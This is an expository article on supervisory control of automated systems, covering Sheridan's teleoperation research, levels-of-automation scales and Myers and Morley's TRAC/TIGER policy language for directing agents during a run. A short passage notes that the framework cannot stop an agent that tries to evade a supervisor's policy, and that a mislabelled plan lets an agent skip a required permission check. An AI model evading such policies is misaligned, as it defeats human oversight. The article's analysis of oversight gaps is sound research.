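# Human supervisory control of autonomous systems: how operators direct agents while they run

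## What is supervisory control, and how does it divide work between a person and a machine?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and corrects it, while the system carries out the detailed work. Pilots work this way with autopilots, and so do the operators of power stations, chemical plants, undersea robots and spacecraft. The description now also fits software agents that act on a person's behalf. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did the most to develop it.

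The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with supervising people. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a supervisor who gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and summarize what happened for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer takes over the staff's role. The more capable the staff or computer, the less the supervisor has to get involved.

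### An arm on the moon

Supervisory control began with the problem of operating a mechanical arm from far away. In the 1960s the operator usually stood close to the arm, often with a direct linkage between hand and machine. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, asked how somebody on Earth could do complicated work with an arm on the moon or further away. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, so an operator who steers the arm continuously sees each movement too late, pushes too far, and then overcorrects.

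Letting the operator feel the forces on the arm makes the delay harder to handle. Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the delayed force pushes back on the hand that is steering, which makes the process unstable. Operators can avoid the instability by making a small move, stopping, and waiting to see the result before the next move. This "move-and-wait" strategy works, but it is slow. A job that takes *T* seconds without delay and needs *N* separate moves takes roughly *T* + *N* × *d* seconds with a round-trip delay of *d* seconds. Forty moves on the moon add about 104 seconds of waiting. With a delay of twenty minutes, which is realistic for Mars, they add more than thirteen hours.

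Nobody can shorten the delay *d*, so the operator cuts the waiting time by reducing *N*. The operator sends a subgoal such as "grasp the block" instead of commanding each movement. A computer next to the arm works out the movements and corrects them using its own sensors, with no delay. If four subgoals replace the forty moves, the total wait for an arm on the moon falls to about ten seconds.

The benefit of supervisory control was less obvious when the operator faced no delay, but Sheridan argued that a local computer can still react faster than a distant person when the arm is about to hit something or drop what it holds. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) tested the general claim in the laboratory, using an undersea-style manipulator to fetch a tool, put it back, remove a nut, take a sample, turn a valve and dig. Even with no delay and a good view, supervisory control could improve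 on every form of manual control except a master/slave arm with force feedback, where the operator moves a replica arm, the remote arm copies it, and the operator feels what the remote arm touches. The benefit therefore depends on how poor the manual alternative is. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation with the same title as the 1967 article, studied a system in which person and computer trade control. It also reported shorter task times and found that supervisory control was the preferred mode.

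### Five functions, and one nut

Sheridan and Hennessy list five things a supervisor does: plan, teach (they write "instruct"), monitor, intervene and learn. The Superman system is simple enough to show all five in one job, taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box.

In planning, the operator decides how to break up the job. Because nuts may point in any direction while the box always stands in the same place, it makes sense to write one program for removing nuts, with positions relative to the hand's starting point, and another for the box, with fixed positions.

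To *teach* the arm, the operator guides it to the nut, records the position with a button, sets the grip strength, rotates the hand half a turn and records that position too. The program then has the arm pull outward and test the resistance. If the resistance exceeds a set force, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and repeats the cycle. Otherwise, the nut is free and the program ends.

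When monitoring, the operator starts the program and watches it run. Sheridan and Hennessy count small adjustments as monitoring, as long as the automatic control continues.

If something goes wrong, the operator *intervenes* by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control arm. The two arms are then in different positions, because only the remote arm moved while the program was running. The system has to correct this mismatch before manual control can resume.

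*Learn.* After some runs the operator may find that the force threshold is wrong for rusty bolts, and changes that line of the program.

These functions repeat at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a fast inner loop. Intervening leads back to new instructions in a slower loop. What the operator learns affects planning only after a long interval.

In *Automation*, Sheridan counts six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. The nut example shows why this distinction might be useful. Suppose the hand slips off during the pull. The arm then meets no resistance, and the program ends as it would if the nut had come free. An operator who sees the arm stop with the nut still on the bolt has to find out whether the grip, the threshold or the thread is at fault, and each calls for a different remedy. In a chemical plant with hundreds of sensors, diagnosis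 can be the hardest part of the job.

The two programs also illustrate the difference between a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, the computer must close a control loop: it acts, senses the result and acts again on what it sensed. The nut-removal program does this, but the box program does not check for the nut. Its arm moves to a recorded position and opens its jaws whether or not they hold one. Such cases fit the broader definition, in which the computer translates commands into detailed actions, or data into displays, without necessarily checking the outcome. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that the supervisor may not know which kind of control is in use, since he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

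The person does not have to perform all five functions. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards when something is badly wrong. The human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and manages less threatening failures entirely. The division of labour therefore varies between systems and between situations within a system, and engineers wanted a way to describe it.

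### Ten levels of automation

An early attempt to divide work between people and machines compared them attribute by attribute. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reports that a committee of the US National Research Council made this comparison in 1951, before the development of a national air traffic control system. The committee rated machines higher on speed, consistency and literal memory, and people higher on judgement, inductive reasoning and coping with variation. A designer following the comparison would assign each task to whichever is better at it. That leaves only two options per task, and most real systems lie somewhere between them.

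Sheridan and Verplank introduced a ten-step scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The table paraphrases the condensed wording that Cummings reprints, and the right-hand column adds current terms for parts of the scale.

| Level | What the computer does | Common term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | Manual control |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
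| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop; management by consent |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop; management by exception |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, in a weak sense |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
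| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | Out of the loop |

A person is *in the loop* if no action takes place without their approval, and *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and may step in. The boundary runs between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, called *management by consent*, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. At level 6, called *management by exception*, it goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. Both can show the operator the same proposal and the same pair of buttons, but if the operator is asleep or busy, the action goes through only at level 6. Level 6 therefore relies on somebody paying attention, which people do badly over long stretches. At level 7 the operator has no veto, but if they learn of an action promptly, they can still stop the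 next one or try to undo the damage.

The scale's levels are numbered in one sequence but describe different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern reporting. It is not clear where to place a machine that asks for approval but gives no account afterwards of what it did. The scale also sets no length for the veto period at level 6, so three seconds and three hours get the same rank, although three seconds may be too short for a person to use the veto in practice.

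*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task (1999)* describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what the system is doing and can take over when they must. On that view, level 10 is not necessarily the goal, and level 5 may be the right choice even if level 8 is technically possible.

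### Four stages

A machine may do all of the sensing and none of the deciding, so a single level of automation can't describe a whole system well. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Their model lets a designer choose a different level for each stage. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

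One example, which Cummings discusses, is the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines lost thrust. The ratings here are rough, and another analyst might well change them by a level or two.

For acquiring information, the instruments automatically measure airspeed and attitude and show the results to the pilots, so level 7 seems about right. Analysis is mixed. According to Cummings, the flight control system of this type of aircraft computes the ideal glide speed after a complete engine failure, which also suggests level 7. But the captain had to work out in his head whether the aircraft could reach an airport, which is level 1. The decision to land on the river was also his, at level 1. The last stage, acting, is at level 7 or higher because the control system trims the aircraft and keeps adjusting its pitch for the landing, which is difficult for a pilot to do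 by hand.

These ratings would average around level 4 or 5, but the computer never suggested a landing site and waited for approval. The average is therefore useless for describing this cockpit, though the four separate ratings are informative.

The stages also affect each other. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed after ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The fault arose in the first stage, but it left the pilots uncertain about everything that followed, and Cummings judged that they lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. A high level of automation at one stage can make the person's work at the next stage harder, and the ratings don't show this.

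### Are levels the right description?

This last point is close to the main objection against levels of automation. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and their colleagues, who study teamwork between people and machines, argue that levels treat work as something to divide, whereas most of it is interdependent. Saying that a task belongs to the machine leaves out what the machine needs from the person to do it, and what the person needs to know about the machine in the meantime. They say a designer should ask, for each part of the activity, what each side must be able to observe, predict and influence in the other. More autonomy may therefore require more communication. On the Hudson, the captain could concentrate on where to land partly because the aircraft was helping to hold a steady glide, and the glide was useful only if he had somewhere to land. The ratings of 1 and 7 record who did what,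 but not how each contribution depended on the other.

Cummings concedes much of this. She notes that levels mostly describe who has the authority to make the final decision, and only to a small degree how the person and machine collaborate. She defends levels on practical grounds. Engineers with no training in human factors tend to treat the person as a disturbance that good design should remove. Levels were never meant as rigid criteria, but they helped these engineers see and discuss the options between "manual" and "automatic". She does not claim that levels show which option to choose. For that, she has found it more useful in teaching to sort tasks by the kind of thinking they demand. Well-practised skills, such as keeping an aircraft on its heading, are good candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable and the situation is fairly predictable. The case for using a person is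 stronger when the situation is more uncertain and the task requires more judgement.

The defence works for levels as a vocabulary, but less well if a designer wants to use them to predict how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions then conflict with what people observe in practice. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. This seems a more serious problem than oversimplification, since every scale simplifies, and "level 5" is still a convenient way to say that the machine needs a person's approval before it acts. But the level alone is poor evidence that the person understands what they are approving.

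### Policies

A level also doesn't specify how an operator would change it. In the simplest systems, the operator uses a switch. A more flexible method is to write rules, called *policies* in this field, for particular actions.

The word "policy" means different things in supervisory control and machine learning. In supervisory control, a policy is an explicit rule, stated outside the agent's own code and changeable while the agent runs, that limits or steers what the agent does. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, a policy is a function π(*a* | *s*) that gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. This function determines the agent's behaviour and is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, which nobody can read directly. An agent can have both kinds, in which case the operator's policy restricts the actions the agent would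 otherwise take under its learned policy.

Suppose the arm from the earlier example is removing nuts along a pipeline, and the operator adds the rule "ask before loosening any nut on a pipe under pressure". The arm now works at level 5 for those nuts and stays at level 7 for all others. Once the pipe has been drained, the operator withdraws the rule and the arm no longer asks. The program for removing nuts stays the same, whereas changing the force threshold in Superman required the operator to edit the program.

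*Adjustable autonomy* is the ability to change which decisions an agent may make alone while it is running. Policies provide this action by action, so the operator never has to pick one level for the whole machine. This removes part of the objection to levels, but the operator still can't learn from a permission rule what the machine is about to do or why. Around 2000, Bradshaw himself was among the researchers who built languages for writing such rules.

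## How can an operator write a policy that changes what a running agent does?

Karen Myers and David Morley built one such language at SRI International, a research institute in California. *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes their framework, TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), in which a human supervisor defines policies that influence agents while they work. Myers and Morley call this property *directability*. They tried out TRAC in a prototype called TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response).

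*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes TIGER, a team of software agents that control simulated trucks and helicopters after a simulated hurricane in Central America. The team mainly gathers information for the rest of the relief effort, such as which bridges are still standing or how much food and water a town needs. It also helps with evacuations and medical emergencies. Each vehicle has its own agent, and a communications agent contacts local officials and aid organisations. A coordinator agent links these agents to the human supervisor. It keeps a pool of waiting tasks and matches them with free vehicles based on factors such as location, priority and road conditions.

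Too much happens in this setting for one commander to run every vehicle. The vehicles still need human direction, because the supervisor may have information the agents lack, and because priorities change as the disaster unfolds.

### How the agents choose what to do

The agents in TIGER follow a standard design, the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent, in which the program stores three kinds of data named with terms from psychology. Beliefs are what the agent treats as true about the world, for example that a certain bridge is down. Desires are the goals it is supposed to achieve. Intentions are the plans it has committed to and is carrying out.

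The agent also has a *plan library*, which programmers write in advance. Each plan is a template for an activity. Its *cue* is the goal or event it responds to, its *preconditions* are facts that must hold before the agent can use it, and its *body* contains the actions to perform and any subgoals to achieve. Most plans also have variables, such as a destination, which the agent fills in when it uses the plan. A plan is *relevant* if its cue matches what has just happened, and *applicable* if its preconditions also hold. If a busy truck receives a new task, a plan with the cue "new task" and the precondition "vehicle free" is relevant but not applicable.

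The agent runs through the same cycle again and again:

1. It collects new goals and events. An event is any change in its beliefs.
2. It looks in the library for plans that are applicable to them.
3. It selects some of these plans and turns them into intentions.
4. It performs a limited number of steps for each current intention, then returns to step 1.

The limit in step 4 lets a truck on a long survey keep checking for news and react to an emergency halfway through. It also lets a policy take effect during execution, because the agent makes new choices on every cycle and a rule the supervisor has just added applies to the next one. The new rule doesn't undo a plan that is already under way, but it can still affect the rest of the job, because large plans break down into subgoals and the agent has to choose a plan for each.

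In each cycle the agent decides whether to respond to a goal or event, which of the applicable plans to use, and which values to give the plan's variables. Myers and Morley define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it may make these decisions on its own. A supervisor can therefore take over choosing the value of one variable in one kind of plan and leave all other decisions to the agent.

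### Permission, consultation and strategy

A *permission requirement* applies management by consent to a single class of actions, which an agent may take only after the supervisor approves. One example from Myers and Morley is "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3". Priorities run from 0 to 10, so a truck must ask before abandoning a survey of priority 5 but not one of priority 3.

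A *consultation requirement* specifies choices that an agent must leave to the supervisor, as in "Consult when selecting locations for staging bases". Under a permission requirement, by contrast, the agent chooses and the supervisor can only accept or reject the result. Consultation seems better for selecting a staging base. If the supervisor has one of twenty possible sites in mind, rejecting proposals until the agent suggests it would be slow.

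A *strategy preference* recommends how an agent should carry out a task but leaves the decision to the agent. A supervisor can tell agents to ask aid organisations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast, which affects their choice of plan. Another preference might tell them to use helicopters for surveys only in sectors that trucks will probably be unable to reach for more than a week, which affects the value of a variable, the type of vehicle. The ten-level scale does not cover strategy preferences, because the agent acts alone with or without them.

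Some instructions that look like strategy preferences are much harder to carry out. Suppose the supervisor orders the agents to keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations, three helicopters are idle, and two tasks arrive at the same moment. Two agents each conclude, reasonably given what they know, that two other helicopters would remain, so both take off and only one is left in reserve. To follow the order, the agents would have to coordinate, but TIGER's policies apply to each agent individually. Myers and Morley left guidance for the whole community of agents to future work.

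The supervisor also has to know what the agents are doing. TIGER's agents report the results of their tasks, the state of the world (such as damage to roads) and the progress of their work, including failures. The supervisor decides how detailed these reports are and whether they arrive at fixed intervals or after certain events. Myers and Morley call this *customizable reporting*. They expect a supervisor to want regular, detailed reports at first, to build an overall picture. In a crisis, the supervisor may need only short summaries of most of the operation and immediate news about a few activities.

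TIGER, unlike the ten-level scale, lets a supervisor set an agent's reporting rules separately from its permissions. For example, the supervisor can have an agent ask before it abandons anything but report only once an hour, or let it act freely and report everything.

### Describing a class of actions

A supervisor probably doesn't know the names of all the plans in the library, let alone the variables inside them. Myers and Morley therefore added a layer of description, which they call a metatheory, on top of the plans. It consists mainly of features and roles.

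A *feature* is a label for a property that distinguishes a plan from its alternatives. For example, two plans for finding a route may have the same cue and preconditions, but one is slow and finds the best route, so it gets the features Optimal and Slow, while the other is fast and uses rules of thumb, so it gets Heuristic and Fast. A *role* names the job a variable does in a plan. If the route plans contain variables called location.1 and location.2, the roles Start and Destination let the supervisor refer to them without knowing those names.

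Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, combine features and roles into an *activity specification*, which describes a class of plans along with the values of their variables:

α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

F⁺ is the set of features that a plan must have and F⁻ the set of features that it must not have. R is a set of roles, and φ is a logical condition on whatever fills those roles. Their example is

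⟨{Survey}, {Heuristic}, {Start, Destination}, sector(Start) = sector(Destination)⟩

A plan matches this specification if it is a survey plan, doesn't rely on rules of thumb, and starts and ends in the same sector.

Policies also need a way to describe the situations in which they apply. This is the job of the *agent context*:

κ = ⟨Φ, Δ, A⟩

In an agent context, Φ contains conditions on the agent's beliefs, Δ describes its goals, and A describes the plans it is already carrying out. The context can therefore depend on what the agent is trying to do and why, whereas an ordinary plan's preconditions generally concern only the state of the world.

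The "why" comes from the goals above the current one. Suppose a truck is choosing a route for a survey that the operations manager requested, and it also has a supply delivery to make later. Choosing the route is its *current* goal. Its *local* goals are the current goal and those above it, in this case the survey. Its *global* goals are all the goals it has, including the delivery. A supervisor who wants careful routes for the operations manager's surveys can write a rule that depends on the truck's local goals. The rule then applies to this route but not to the route for the delivery.

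A strategy preference rule is a pair ⟨κ, α⟩. In a situation that matches κ, the agent should choose a plan that matches α. The other two kinds of policy also start with an agent context:

| Policy | Second part | Effect when the context matches |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requirement | An activity specification | The agent asks before it executes a matching plan |
| Consultation requirement | A role | The supervisor chooses the value of any variable with that role |
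| Strategy preference | An activity specification | The agent should choose a matching plan |

Myers and Morley translate the policy "When in radio contact, consult when selecting locations for staging bases" into a context made up of one belief, that the agent is in radio contact, and one role, Staging-Base. Once the agent goes out of radio range, the context no longer matches and the agent picks the site itself.

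The formal definition of a consultation requirement is narrower than the informal one. It is based on roles, so it covers only the values of variables. It therefore excludes another of their examples, in which the agent consults the supervisor about how to respond when a survey fails, because that is a choice between plans. The prototype seems to have been narrower still. They report support for permission requirements in the truck and helicopter agents but don't mention consultation requirements in operation.

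### From an English sentence to a choice of plan

*Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* contains an example simple enough to follow all the way through. The supervisor's instruction is "Adopt medical emergency tasks that involve more than 5 people". As a rule, it looks like this:

| Part of the instruction | Place in the rule | Formal content |
|---|---|---|
| (Implied: when deciding about a new task) | κ, feature of the current goal | TaskResponse |
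| "medical emergency tasks" | κ, condition on the current goal | task-type(CurrentTask) = medical |
| "more than 5 people" | κ, condition on the current goal | task-number-affected(CurrentTask) > 5 |
| "Adopt" | α, required feature | Adopt |

CurrentTask is the task the agent is deciding about, which may be different from the job its vehicle is doing. The rest of the rule is empty, so it sets no conditions on the agent's beliefs or on the plans under way, and it prohibits no features.

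In this simplified version of TIGER, an agent has three plans for responding to a new task, and each vehicle can work on only one task at a time:

| Plan | Precondition | What the agent does | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-Response | Vehicle free | Starts the task | Adopt |
| Delay-Response | Vehicle busy | Puts the task in its queue | Adopt, Delay |
| Ignore-Response | None | Leaves the task to other agents | Ignore |

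Suppose the coordinator notifies a truck of a medical emergency affecting eight people. All three plans have the right cue, so they are all relevant. If the truck is free, Immediate-Response and Ignore-Response are applicable. The agent then compares its situation with the rule's context. The rule applies because the agent is deciding about a new task, the task is medical, and more than five people are affected. The agent then filters out every applicable plan that doesn't match the activity specification. It removes Ignore-Response, which lacks the feature Adopt, and the truck sets off under Immediate-Response.

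The result depends on the situation:

| Situation | Applicable plans | Plans left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people, vehicle free | Immediate-Response, Ignore-Response | Immediate-Response |
| Eight people, vehicle busy | Delay-Response, Ignore-Response | Delay-Response |
| Four people, vehicle free | Immediate-Response, Ignore-Response | Both |

When four people are affected, the rule's context doesn't match, so the agent satisfies the rule whatever it does. It chooses between the two plans by its usual criteria.

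The case of the busy vehicle is more troubling. A supervisor who gives this instruction in the middle of a disaster probably expects somebody to go and help. The agent puts the emergency in its queue, finishes its survey first, and has still followed the rule to the letter, because the programmers gave Delay-Response the feature Adopt. (Myers and Morley later discuss a case in which every vehicle is busy and treat Delay-Response as though it required a free vehicle, which would leave the agent with no plan at all. But this contradicts their own definition of the plan.)

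The supervisor could tighten the rule by adding Delay to the prohibited features. An agent with a free truck would behave as before, but if the truck were busy, the filter would remove both applicable plans and leave the agent with no response unless it could first free the truck. Myers and Morley discuss this problem along with contradictory policies.

The meaning of a policy depends heavily on labels that somebody else attached to the plans, perhaps years earlier. A missing label could do more harm than an ambiguous one. If a programmer writes a plan that drops a survey and forgets to label it with the feature Abandon, a policy that requires permission to abandon surveys won't apply to that plan. The agent will drop the survey without asking, and nothing will alert the supervisor that the policy has failed.

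A rule can also set the details of what the agent does. *Directing Agent Communities* gives a rule for medical emergencies that affect more than ten people and whose severity exceeds the priority of the agent's current task. Severity and priority both run from 0 to 10, so the agent can compare them directly. The rule recommends that the agent adopt a new task with a priority equal to the emergency's severity. Suppose a truck is on a survey of priority 4 when fourteen people are hurt in an emergency of severity 7. The truck should take on the emergency as a task of priority 7. This new priority also affects the truck's next decision. If another large emergency, of severity 6, occurs while the truck is on the way, the rule does not apply to it, because 6 is less than 7.

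This rule uses SHOULD, which, like its counterpart SHOULD-NOT, expresses a recommendation. If the agent lacks the resources to take on the emergency, it can't follow the recommendation.

### When the supervisor says no

Strategy preferences affect which plan the agent selects. Permission requirements apply after the agent selects a plan and before it starts executing that plan. Myers and Morley implement the permission check with *metalevel plans*, plans that control the selection and execution of other plans.

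They give the permission requirement "Seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager" as an example. Its context is that the agent is pursuing a survey request from the operations manager. Its activity specification covers plans with the feature Abandon, if the task that the agent would abandon is a survey. Now suppose a truck is on such a survey and finds the road blocked. Its library might offer three applicable plans, in this order of preference: abandon the survey, transfer it back to the coordinator, or postpone it and do another task in the meantime. The agent would then proceed as follows:

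1. It takes the plan it ranks highest, abandoning the survey.
2. It checks its permission requirements. The context matches, since the survey is for the operations manager, and the plan has the feature Abandon. The agent needs permission.
3. It asks the supervisor, who refuses.
4. It takes the next plan in its ranking, transferring the survey, and checks again. This plan has the feature Transfer but not Abandon, so the agent doesn't need permission.
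5. It transfers the survey to the coordinator, who may give it to a helicopter.

If the supervisor had also required permission for transfers and refused that too, the agent would have moved on to postponing the survey. An agent keeps trying plans until it finds one it is allowed to execute or runs out of applicable plans. Myers and Morley don't specify what a truck at a blocked road does if it runs out.

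An advantage of this procedure is that the supervisor answers questions only about plans the agent would otherwise execute. The agent asks about a low-ranked plan only after the supervisor has refused every plan ranked above it.

But the agent learns from a refusal only that one plan is forbidden. The supervisor may have refused because somebody has to survey that road, in which case handing the job to a helicopter is a good outcome. Or the supervisor may have wanted this particular truck to stay near the road, in which case transferring the survey is as bad as abandoning it. The agent can't distinguish these cases, so it does the same thing in both. A supervisor who wants to prevent the transfer has to anticipate it and write another policy.

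The check also runs inside the agent, so it protects the supervisor only as long as the agent's metalevel plans work properly. Other researchers preferred to enforce policies from outside the agent.

### What the framework assumes

TRAC assumes that the agents could do their jobs without a supervisor. Their plan libraries cover everything their tasks require, and policies adjust their behaviour to suit the supervisor's preferences. Yet Myers and Morley justify human direction partly by pointing to tasks that are too complex for programmers to specify behaviour for every eventuality. The two positions are compatible if the agents have the plans they need but lack judgement about *when* to use them. For example, if the supervisor learns by telephone that a river is about to flood a road, they can add one rule that makes the agents send helicopters instead of trucks, because the agents already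 have plans for doing so. A new rule wouldn't help if a village needed something for which the agents had no plan.

TRAC deliberately limits policies to ranking or excluding plans that are already in the library, so a policy can never add a new one. Myers and Morley note that much of the work on policies for managing distributed computer systems does let people define new behaviour. They see the appeal, since an operator could then extend what an agent can do while it runs, but they warn that without careful control, an operator could create incorrect or dangerous capabilities. With TRAC's restriction, a badly written policy can make an agent choose the wrong plan, or no plan, but every action the agent takes is still one that a programmer wrote and could have tested.

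An agent may act without asking unless a policy requires otherwise. Myers and Morley chose this default because they were interested in settings where agents need a great deal of autonomy. The opposite default would forbid everything the supervisor hadn't approved in advance, which would probably bring the vehicles to a halt in a hurricane. But the permissive default requires the supervisor to foresee what could go wrong, because an agent can take a harmful action without asking if no policy covers it.

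Finally, the agents are cooperative and share the supervisor's interests. A truck may turn down a task because its current one has a higher priority, but this happens only because its information differs from the supervisor's. The framework has no defence against an agent that tries to evade a policy, a possibility that researchers later studied in work on agents that accept correction.

Cooperation is also one-sided, since only the supervisor can change how much autonomy an agent has. Myers and Morley mention an alternative with shared control, in which an agent could raise a conflict between a policy and its goals with the supervisor before complying. That would help the busy truck with an emergency in its queue, because its agent could ask whether "adopt" meant "go now".

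### Evidence and later work

TIGER shows that a program can take such rules, match them against an agent's situation, and change which plan the agent selects, but not whether this helps people. Myers and Morley wrote in 2001 that TIGER "already demonstrates the value of directability technology" for people who manage complex groups of agents. However, *Directing Agent Communities* and *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* contain no experiment with users, and no user evaluation of TIGER appears to have been published elsewhere. TIGER had an interface, but the project's scope excluded questions of human-computer interaction.

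We therefore don't know how quickly a supervisor under pressure could write a correct policy, or how often the agents would follow it in ways the supervisor didn't intend. The queued emergency suggests that such unintended behavior could be common, since it arises in an example with only three plans and one rule.

Later systems extended the idea from disaster relief to office work. *The SPARK Agent Framework* (Morley and Myers, 2004) presents a new BDI system that also lets users direct agents, and reports its use in a manager's personal assistant. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) calls the user's instructions "advice". In this framework, delegated tasks may conflict or be impossible to carry out, so the agent has to decide which goals to adopt. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and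 colleagues, 2006), a position paper, distinguishes user-based from agent-based approaches to adjustable autonomy. TIGER is user-based, since the supervisor states in advance which decisions to hand over.

Directability is harder to achieve with agents that learn their behaviour. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) defines the term almost exactly as Myers and Morley did, but the project's agents learned by reinforcement. The team had hoped to let operators change the weights of mission goals in real time, but found that the technique wasn't mature enough to include in the interface. Operators could instead choose between agents trained beforehand with different priorities, such as one that saves fuel and one that is more aggressive, but then had few ways to direct specific actions. They had far more control over the run-time assurance system, a separate component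 that monitors the agent and overrides unsafe actions. They could change its parameters, set priorities among them and switch some of them on or off. The limited control over the agents is perhaps to be expected, because a policy in TIGER refers to plans that programmers have labelled with features such as Abandon or Delay, and a neural network trained by reinforcement doesn't normally have labelled plans.

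## What happens when the operator's policies conflict?

A supervisor adds policies one at a time, often hours apart, and eventually two of them conflict. Suppose the supervisor in TIGER's simulated hurricane has told the agents to take on medical emergencies that affect more than five people. Later, worried about gaps in the map, the supervisor adds a rule against delaying surveys. A truck halfway through a survey then receives a report of an emergency affecting eight people. If it can respond only by pausing the survey, it has to break one of the two rules.

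TIGER's original method, which filters out every plan that doesn't match the rules, fails here. The medical rule removes the plan to ignore the emergency and the survey rule removes the plan to pause the survey, so no plan remains. The truck would presumably continue its survey, since nothing has interrupted it. It would not go to the eight people, although neither the supervisor nor the agent had decided against going.

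### Contradictory rules and blocked plans

Myers and Morley call this a *plan selection conflict*, in which several rules make incompatible recommendations for the same goal in the same cycle. The truck's case is a *direct* conflict, because the contradiction already exists when the agent chooses. Direct conflicts, which are easy to detect, also occur when two rules recommend different plans but the agent may use only one, or when they fill the same role with different values, such as two depots for one delivery.

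In an *indirect* conflict, the recommended plans are compatible at first but obstruct each other later. One rule might lead a truck to take on a long survey, and another might lead it to accept a delivery for the same evening, when it has fuel for only one. Myers and Morley leave indirect conflicts unsolved. Predicting such interference was an open research problem, and it affects any program that does several things at once, with or without policies.

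A *situated conflict* can arise from a single rule. For example, if the supervisor tightens the medical rule to prohibit queueing, a busy truck has no plan left. The rule is consistent, but the truck's current task blocks the immediate response that the rule recommends. An agent can sometimes remove the obstacle, such as its own current task, but it can't change bad weather.

### Can rules about autonomy conflict?

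Myers and Morley claim that inconsistent recommendations can arise from strategy preferences but not from rules for adjustable autonomy, which are permission and consultation requirements. They don't argue for this, but the reason is that these requirements only add occasions when the agent must ask. If one rule requires permission to abandon surveys and another requires permission to abandon any task with a priority above 3, an agent about to abandon an important survey can ask once and satisfy both. A contradiction would require a rule such as "never ask me about surveys", which a supervisor can't write in TRAC.

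The claim is less secure when a permission requirement meets a strategy preference. The truck at a blocked road can again abandon its survey, transfer it or postpone it. Suppose a preference excludes transferring or postponing surveys, and abandoning them requires permission. The filter leaves only abandonment, so the agent asks for permission. If the supervisor refuses, the agent has again run out of plans, just as it would if the two rules contradicted each other. Myers and Morley are right only in the narrow sense that the rules are consistent on paper.

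The claim also depends on TRAC having few kinds of rule. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, studied policies for managing large computer systems, including authorisations, which permit or forbid an activity, and obligations, which require someone to do something or refrain from it. These policies can conflict when an obligation requires an activity that an authorisation forbids.

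### Scoring the plans

Myers and Morley's remedy for plan selection conflicts is to replace the filter with a score. Each rule *q* has a priority, and the score of a plan *p* is

GRanking(*p*) = Σ GPriority(*q*) over all *q* in *Q*⁺ − Σ GPriority(*q*) over all *q* in *Q*⁻

where *Q*⁺ is the set of current rules that the plan satisfies and *Q*⁻ the set that it violates. The agent prefers the plan with the highest score. If the medical rule has priority 5 and the survey rule priority 3, the truck's two options compare as follows:

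| Plan | Medical rule (5) | Survey rule (3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the survey and go | Satisfied | Violated | 5 − 3 = +2 |
| Ignore the emergency | Violated | Satisfied | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The truck goes to the emergency.

Subtracting the priorities of violated rules doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. A plan either satisfies or violates each rule. If all the priorities add up to *T* and a plan satisfies rules whose priorities add up to *S*, its score is *S* − (*T* − *S*) = 2*S* − *T*. Since *T* is the same for every plan, the plan with the highest *S* also has the highest score.

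Because priorities add up, several minor rules can outweigh a major one. Suppose that instead of the survey rule the supervisor has written three rules of priority 2: don't delay surveys, finish one sector before leaving it, and don't drive the same road twice. Pausing the survey violates all three and scores 5 − 6 = −1, while ignoring the emergency scores +1. The truck therefore ignores the emergency, even though the supervisor gave the medical rule more than twice the priority of any other. The three rules may even express the same concern, in which case the supervisor has given it more weight just by repeating it.

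One way to prevent this is to compare plans on the highest-priority rule first and use lower ones only to break ties. The agent would then break any number of priority-4 rules to satisfy one priority-5 rule, which may be no better. Myers and Morley note that other criteria for combining priorities are possible but don't compare them.

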